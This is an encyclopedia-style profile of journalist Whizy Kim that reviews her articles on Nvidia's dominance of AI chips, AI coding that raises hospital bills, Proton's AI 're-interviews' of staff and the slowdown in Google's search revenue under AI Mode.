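# Whizy Kim: a journalist's career at Refinery29, Vox and Tech Brew

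## From work and money at Refinery29 to billionaires at Vox

Whizy Kim is a journalist who writes for the technology publication Tech Brew. She was previously a senior reporter at Vox and, before that, a senior writer at Refinery29, where she covered work and money. She now regularly covers AI, which was not in the job description when Vox hired her in March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

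Refinery29 is a lifestyle and news site aimed mainly at young women. Vox is a general news site that Ezra Klein, Melissa Bell and Matthew Yglesias launched at Vox Media in 2014. It promises to explain the news to people who have, in the words of the profile in Hachette Book Group's *Vox*, "too much information and too little context". Recode was Vox's technology and business section. It began as a separate site under the journalists Walt Mossberg and Kara Swisher, and Vox Media later bought it and folded it into Vox.

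### The hiring note

On 2 March 2022 Samantha Oltman, a senior editor at Recode, told the newsroom that Kim would be "our new senior reporter covering billionaire power and influence" and would report to Oltman. Roush (2022) published Oltman's note the same day in *Kim joins Vox to cover billionaires*, on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Kim's biography on Tech Brew's *Whizy Kim* page also gives her Vox title as senior reporter.

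Oltman also described the job Kim was leaving. Kim had regularly covered work and money at Refinery29, and Oltman mentioned her coverage of student debt, Covid relief policies, professional burnout and the billionaire space race. The space race was the contest between the private rocket companies of Jeff Bezos, Richard Branson and Elon Musk. It drew the most publicity in July 2021, when Branson and Bezos each flew to the edge of space within nine days of one another.

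Of these topics, only the space race was directly about the very rich. Student debt, relief policy and burnout concern people who work for a living or owe money, and it would be a stretch to call them early reporting on billionaires. But they also deal with who has money and what it lets them do, and Oltman seems to have had something like that in mind when she wrote that Kim's "previous work and unique perspective" had prepared her to cover the significance of billionaires' power "and how they wield it". Oltman named no particular article, so how much the space coverage counted in the decision is a guess. Her note is good evidence for Kim's title and beat but, because it was also a welcome to a new colleague, rather weak evidence for anything else.

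Oltman asked for reporting on billionaires' power, rather than profiles of them or a running count of their fortunes. That brief can cover a lot, since much of a modern billionaire's power comes from a company.

### Nvidia, March 2024

Two years later, Kim wrote about such a company in *How Nvidia beat everyone else in the AI race* (Kim, 2024), which set out to explain to general readers how a maker of computer parts had come to be worth $2 trillion. Vox published the article in its money section on 7 March 2024. It may not have been her first on AI, and it does not show whether her editors had formally widened her beat or she was covering AI simply because that was where the money was.

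Kim still includes a billionaire, but gives him only one sentence. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and then its chief executive, had a fortune of around $70 billion. Kim put that at more than 1,700 percent above its 2019 level, which implies he started with a little under $4 billion. Nvidia's market value rose twentyfold over roughly the same years, from about $100 billion to $2 trillion. Huang's wealth had roughly tracked the share price, so Kim had to explain Nvidia's chips to explain his fortune.

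Kim began her account in 1993, when three electrical engineers founded Nvidia to make graphics cards for video games. A graphics card, or graphics processing unit (GPU), draws the picture on a screen. Because a picture has millions of points that need similar sums, a GPU is built to do many simple calculations at once, while a computer's central processor handles fewer, more varied tasks. For most of its history, Nvidia sold GPUs to gamers. In the prospectus for its 1999 share sale, the company told investors that its future depended on the growth of software that used 3D graphics.

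The turning point came in 2006 with CUDA, which Kim called a programming language but is more exactly a platform of programming tools. It let programmers use Nvidia's graphics cards for calculations unrelated to graphics. The cards turned out to be well suited to cryptocurrency mining and to machine learning, because training an AI model consists largely of the same kind of repeated arithmetic as graphics. It also helped that Amazon started its cloud business the same year and that large data centers were being built around the world. Kim made clear that Nvidia's foresight had limits, since the company had also tried and failed to become a major maker of mobile phone chips.

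Nvidia's competitors were part of the answer to the question in Kim's title. Intel, long the dominant American chipmaker, was worth twice as much as Nvidia in 2019 but then lost ground after several missteps, including a late start on AI chips. "Their competitors were asleep at the wheel," Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, told Kim.

Kim's revenue figures show how recently Nvidia's main business shifted from games to data centers. A few years before the article, games brought in about $5.5 billion a year and data centers about $2.9 billion. In the company's 2021 fiscal year, with people stuck at home, gaming revenue rose 41 percent and data center revenue 124 percent. Applied to the earlier figures, those increases give about $7.8 billion for games and $6.5 billion for data centers, so games still led narrowly. By 2024 data centers had overtaken them. Kim also gave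 a rise of 400 percent for 2023, which must refer to the data center business alone, because she later put Nvidia's total revenue at about $60 billion, up 126 percent.

Some of Kim's comparisons of Nvidia's size are less exact than they seem. She set the company's $2 trillion valuation beside a global AI market of a bit under $200 billion and called the latter a "paltry fraction". But such market estimates normally count a year's sales, while a company's market value is the price investors put on all its future profits. The comparison with OpenAI, then valued at around $80 billion, is fairer because both figures are company valuations.

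#### Why the chips cost so much

The middle of the article covers prices, where Kim's old beat overlaps with her new subject. Nvidia's data center chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The best sometimes sold for over $40,000 on sites such as Amazon and eBay, and some customers in 2023 waited as long as 11 months for delivery. AMD, a rival chipmaker, was reportedly selling a comparable product to customers like Microsoft for $10,000 to $15,000.

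That gap probably overstates the difference, because it compares the top price on an open marketplace with what a very large buyer reportedly paid. Profit margins are better evidence. Nvidia's gross margin in its latest quarter was 76 percent, and AMD's was 47 percent. Kim described Nvidia's margin as a cost of 24 cents for every dollar of sales, which is correct for making the product but excludes research and most salaries. Even so, a company facing close competition would struggle to sustain a 76 percent margin.

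Kim reported several explanations for why Nvidia could keep its margin. Nvidia's admirers held that the company had bet on AI early, wrote better software, and benefited from how much AI infrastructure already ran on its products. If they were right, the high prices were a reward for investment and might last. Erik Peinert of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, instead attributed the high prices to a shortage, because TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, had been unable to keep up with demand for years. If he was right, the margin should shrink as supply grows.

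The third explanation, and the least flattering to Nvidia, came from a Wall Street Journal report. The chief executive of Groq, an AI chip startup, claimed that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were meeting other suppliers. Groq competes with Nvidia and had an obvious interest in the story, so Kim attributed the claim to its chief executive. She accepted that Nvidia had invested in AI well before others paid attention, but not that this explained everything.

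Kim wrote that more than 70 percent of AI chips came from Nvidia and that the European Union had started to look into possible abuses in the industry. She also discussed Nvidia's attempt, announced in 2020, to buy Arm for $40 billion. Arm designs the chip architecture in most modern smartphones, and by her account the US Federal Trade Commission blocked the purchase. Peinert saw the deal as an attempt to control something most of the industry relied on, and he worried about a firm with "so much pricing power" and no effective competition. Oltman had hired Kim to ask a similar question about individuals.

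#### Whether it could last

Kim devoted the last part of the article to doubts, the most concrete of which concerned Nvidia's own customers. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google all bought its chips and wanted to compete with it, partly to share in the profits and partly because their bills had become so large. Luria told her that Microsoft had gone from spending less than 10 percent of its capital budget on Nvidia to spending nearly 40 percent, which he thought could not continue.

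Kim had a technical doubt about Nvidia's lead as well. Training is the process of building an AI model from data, while inference is the use of a finished model, as when ChatGPT answers a question. In early 2024, much of the industry's money was still going into training, which called for the most powerful chips, and Nvidia was strongest in those. Kim argued that inference would need fewer of these chips, so Nvidia's lead could slip once inference became the larger business. This doesn't necessarily mean less demand for Nvidia, though. A model is trained a limited number of times, but people may use it billions of times, and that volume can make up for the lower requirement per answer. She also reported a concern from Ben Bajarin, who heads the research firm Creative Strategies, that Nvidia might find it hard to keep improving its chips enough to sell each new one. Engineers were finding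 it harder to fit more transistors onto each chip.

Nvidia was also worth more than Amazon, on about $60 billion of annual revenue against Amazon's nearly $575 billion. Investors were paying about $33 for each dollar of Nvidia's yearly sales and less than $4 for each dollar of Amazon's. The comparison is a little unfair to Nvidia, which kept far more of each dollar as profit than a retailer can. But Kim was still right that the price only made sense if the company kept growing very fast.

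She had some reason to wonder about that in March 2024, because traffic to ChatGPT had fallen since the previous May and some investors were becoming more careful. Luria expected that disappointment would soon follow too much excitement, as it usually does with a new technology, but he did not think this made AI a bubble.

Nvidia's value instead doubled. By December 2025 the company was worth more than $4 trillion, as Fortune (2025) reported in an interview with Stephen Witt, who had written a book about it. Kim never advised readers to sell, though anyone who took her article that way would have missed the gain. She said the safe bet was that Nvidia would soon be as familiar a name as Apple or Google, and that forecast has held up well. The high share price does not resolve the concern about market power. If Peinert was right that Nvidia faced no effective competition, investors had one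 more reason to pay a high price for its shares.

Kim's choice of interviewees fits this balance. Luria and Bajarin study companies for a living, and Peinert's organization campaigns against monopolies. She quoted nobody from Nvidia and no AI developer. As a result, the article is strong on prices and rivals but includes little about what the chips' buyers were getting for their money. Its coverage of AI in daily life is a list of examples: summaries in the office messaging service Slack, new features on TikTok and Instagram, and the cloud services behind Netflix. Most of these were additions to products people already had. They were reasonable examples for early 2024, before AI agents could carry out long pieces of work.

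Kim has covered Jensen Huang's departure as head of Nvidia for Tech Brew. Colette Kress, the finance chief, is running the company while the board looks for a permanent successor. Kim's Tech Brew biography doesn't include the date she left Vox, but by 12 June 2026 Fortune's *Whizy Kim* page listed her work under a joint byline with Tech Brew.

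## Technology and AI reporting at Tech Brew

Tech Brew is a technology news site and newsletter from Morning Brew, a business news company that built its audience with free daily emails. Its stated aim is to help readers understand "what's new and why it matters". Kim's Tech Brew biography lists only her current and previous jobs. A longer line under one of her articles adds a broad description of her beat, "all the ways tech intersects with our lives".

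Neither version gives a start date or a reason for the move. She changed jobs in the 27 months between her Nvidia article for Vox and 12 June 2026, when Fortune republished one of her Tech Brew articles. June 2026 is only the latest possible date, since nothing suggests that the article was her first for Tech Brew.

Fortune syndicates some of Tech Brew's articles, with a note that Tech Brew published them first, so the joint byline doesn't mean that Kim worked for Fortune. By July 2026, Fortune had run two of Kim's articles. One was about AI and hospital bills. The other, which it ran on 25 June, was about the release date and $80 price of the video game GTA 6.

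In autumn 2026, Kim wrote about General Motors' plan to put a new AI assistant in its cars, Apple's hope of selling a $1,000 home robot the following year, and a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The summary line under the Binance article's headline raised the possibility of "a dangerous new era" for financial institutions and readers' money. Editors often write these lines, so the wording may not be hers.

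### Hospital bills, June 2026

In Tech Brew's *AI's healthcare side hustle*, Kim wrote that one of the most widespread uses of AI in health care so far was making bills bigger, though many people had expected it to make care cheaper by cutting paperwork or staff. Her main source was a new report from PwC, the accounting and consulting firm.

American hospitals and doctors bill insurers using standard codes for diagnoses and services, and insurers usually pay more when the code is for a sicker patient. Many hospitals and doctors now use ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the medical record. Kim explained that these tools pick up details that a rushed clinician might have lumped into one broad code. The extra details can justify a higher-paying code even if the patient gets the same care. The hospital gains immediately at the insurer's expense, and employers and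 patients then pay through higher premiums.

Kim cited an analysis by Blue Cross Blue Shield, an association of health insurers. At some hospitals, the share of maternity admissions coded for acute posthemorrhagic anemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding, rose from 4 percent in 2022 to 12.3 percent in 2025. Blood transfusions, a common treatment for the condition, barely increased. Auditors then checked the hospital system with the steepest rise and found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria. The insurers estimated that more intensive coding had added $22 million over three years to maternity spending at the hospitals studied.

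After the reporting, Kim argued that AI's promoters pitch it as a way to trim waste, but that one of the first things it had optimized in health care was "how to charge you more". She ended with an unnamed health insurance executive, who said companies would ask how AI could further their self-interest.

Kim proposed no remedy. She took no position in the article on regulating AI billing, and she didn't discuss AI safety.

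#### Does the PwC report support the headline?

Fortune republished the article as *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* (Kim, 2026). The rest of the headline cited a PwC report as showing that one of AI's first jobs was "charging you more". The report supports much of this, but not all of it.

PwC's *Medical cost trend* puts AI billing tools first among five "inflators", PwC's term for factors that raise costs. The others are hospital and doctor prices, drugs, mental health care, and arbitration over out-of-network bills. Nearly 70 percent of the insurers surveyed put AI in their top three, though only about 20 percent put it first.

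PwC ranked the five cost pressures by how far it expected each to push costs above their historical trend, not by how much each contributed to the total. A small cost growing unusually fast can therefore rank above a much larger one growing at its normal pace. PwC's chapter on AI does not estimate how much of the overall increase comes from AI. Kim correctly called AI the top-ranked new pressure but not the biggest driver, and cited one of the report's authors, who had told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that labor and supplies still accounted for more. A subheading in AJMC's *AI Billing, GLP-1s Among Forces Driving 9% Health Cost Spike* (2026) called AI the "top-ranked cost driver", which is easier to misread.

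The 9 percent figure is PwC's projection of how much the cost of treating a patient in an employer's health plan will rise in 2027, assuming the same benefits. Tech Brew's standfirst said that costs "may jump as much as 9%", but PwC's figure for 2026 is also 9 percent, revised up from 8.5, so PwC expects costs to keep rising at the same fast pace. Kim did mention in the text that the two rates matched.

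A bigger weakness is that the evidence came from insurers. PwC surveyed and interviewed actuaries, the specialists who estimate future claims, at 27 health insurers covering more than 103 million people in employer plans. Insurers see the claims, so they are well placed to notice a change in coding. But they also negotiate prices with hospitals and have an interest in making higher bills look excessive. The Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis has the same problem. Kim quoted an insurance executive but nobody from a hospital.

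The best evidence from the other side is a study of AI scribes at the University of California, San Francisco, which PwC also cited. It measured doctors' output in relative value units, which Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, uses to set doctors' pay. Using a scribe was associated with 0.04 more units per visit, 0.80 more visits per week and 1.81 more units per week. PwC put the extra revenue at about $3,044 per doctor per year, which equals 1.81 units a week for 52 weeks at Medicare's 2025 rate of roughly $32 a unit. That total includes payment for the extra visits, which probably account for more than half of the gain, since a routine follow-up visit is worth at least 1.3 units. The study supports the claim that doctors bill more per visit with AI, but the increase was small, and much of the extra money seems to have paid for additional care.

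Some of the higher coding may be justified. If a busy doctor used to leave real complications out of the notes, a fuller record corrects an undercharge. PwC wrote that it was not claiming that every increase was unwarranted. Its online summary, *Behind the numbers 2027* (2026), was even milder, describing providers as seeking "accurate reimbursement for appropriate care".

The maternity audit is hard to explain that way, since most of the cases it covered failed the clinical test. However, the auditors looked at the hospital system with the steepest rise, where one would expect the worst results. Transfusions also rose from 0.8 to 1.2 percent of admissions, according to PwC. That is a 50 percent increase, though it is small compared with the tripling of anemia diagnoses. Neither Kim nor PwC showed that these hospitals had used AI to write the extra codes. Kim wrote only that the rise in coding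 "coincides with" hospitals' growing use of AI for billing.

As for AI's "first jobs", PwC cited a survey of 43 health systems in which note-taking was the only use of AI that all had at least begun to adopt. Hospitals adopted the scribes to relieve burnout among clinicians, according to DHInsights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026), so higher revenue may have started as a welcome side effect. "Charging you more" is a fair summary of Kim's argument, but Fortune's headline credited it to PwC, which had made a narrower claim about payments from insurers.

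Kim also acknowledged that AI might eventually lower costs by automating administrative work or catching illnesses earlier. In Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026), Hossein Estiri of Harvard Medical School similarly expected the enthusiasm for administrative uses to fade and hospitals to turn to uses that keep people healthier. A month later, DHInsights reported that insurers were already taking back some of the extra payments to hospitals.

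### Keeping a job at Proton, October 2026

In *AI is changing how you get—and keep—your job*, Kim returned to the subject of work, which she had covered at Refinery29. The article examines how AI is changing the way employers judge people, including those they have already hired. She began with Proton, the Swiss company behind the encrypted email service Proton Mail, which had decided to "re-interview" existing staff. The standfirst called this "the sharpest example yet" of the change.

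The facts about Proton came from a leaked internal email. Cox (2026) broke the story on 26 October in *Proton To 'Re-Interview' Staff About AI*, published by the technology news site 404 Media. Proton planned to question some employees about how they used AI, and warned them in the email that the interviews were "consequential". Proton would use the results in a review that might affect people's roles or their "continued employment", according to extracts in Bot Mutiny's *Proton Re-Interviews Staff About AI Use* (2026).

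The interviewers were to be leaders with "strong AI capability" from outside each employee's team and reporting line. This might have limited favoritism, but it also meant that people who had never worked with an employee would help decide whether that employee stayed. Proton stood to gain a workforce better at using AI, while the staff carried nearly all the risk.

Constantin (2026), in *Proton CEO*, reported for the technology site The Next Web that Proton denied planning layoffs and that the interviews were due to start on 4 November. Her headline quoted the chief executive, Andy Yen, as saying "This will be the last year that we hire engineers". That does not contradict the denial, because a company can stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

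Yen called off the re-interviews on 30 October, after a 404 Media investigation into how hard he was pushing AI at Proton despite security concerns (Cox, 2026, *Proton’s CEO Cancels AI ‘Re-Interviews’*). Kim's article probably came out in the four days between the leak and the cancellation, since Tech Brew lists it just below her article on Google's results of 28 October. Her sharpest example was therefore a plan that Proton never carried out. It is still evidence of what one employer was prepared to put in writing, but a single plan can't show how common such reviews are.

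*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey study of the US labor market, found that demand for AI fluency had increased elevenfold since 2022, which fits Kim's point that employers are changing what they look for. The study's figure of roughly 11 million workers who may have to leave declining occupations is a projection for the next decade, not a count of jobs already lost, and the study suggests that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

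### Google's missing clicks, October 2026

In *Google needs you to please click on its links*, Kim considered whether Google's AI was responsible for slower growth in its search business and whether more advertising would help. AI Mode is a version of Google Search that answers questions in writing instead of mainly listing links. Google makes most of its search money when people click on ads, so it can lose revenue when an answer saves the user a click.

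Google's search revenue grew 19 percent year over year in the first quarter of 2026 and 17 percent in the second. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* that growth fell to 12 percent in the third. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 8 percent. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why* that AI Mode was only one of the reasons given for the slowdown. The line under Kim's headline also described AI Mode as "partly to blame".

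Google accepted some of the blame. *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, on the "lower monetization we're seeing in AI mode". Google was earning less from searches in that mode, even though it was handling more searches than ever. Landymore also noted that search advertising had dropped below half of Google's $128 billion in quarterly revenue for the first time. But that share can fall when other parts of the company grow faster. Search revenue was still rising, so the article's title goes too far.

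Users may well be better off, at least if the answers are right, but other businesses lose out along with Google. Publishers lose visitors when people don't click through to their sites, and advertisers lose the chance to reach customers. Apple is also affected because Google pays it a share of the advertising revenue from searches in Safari. The Information's *How Apple Got Caught Up in Google Search Ads Slowdown* linked the slowdown to Apple's services business and reported that Google's shares had fallen 18 percent since the results.

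Google responded by starting to show ads in AI Mode outside the United States. Kim wrote in the standfirst that including more ads "might not be the right fix". There is a reasonable case for Google's plan. If AI Mode had no ads abroad, Google lost the advertising revenue from every search that moved there from the ordinary results page, and new ads should recover some of it.

Kim's doubt looks stronger given what advertisers said later. Landymore reported in November that Marshall Evans, who buys search ads for small businesses, had cut one client's monthly spending from $2,000 to $500 over the previous year. Evans complained that AI took up too much of the results page, and he had moved the money to Reddit and streaming services such as Tubi. More ad space in AI Mode would bring that money back only if people clicked on the ads.
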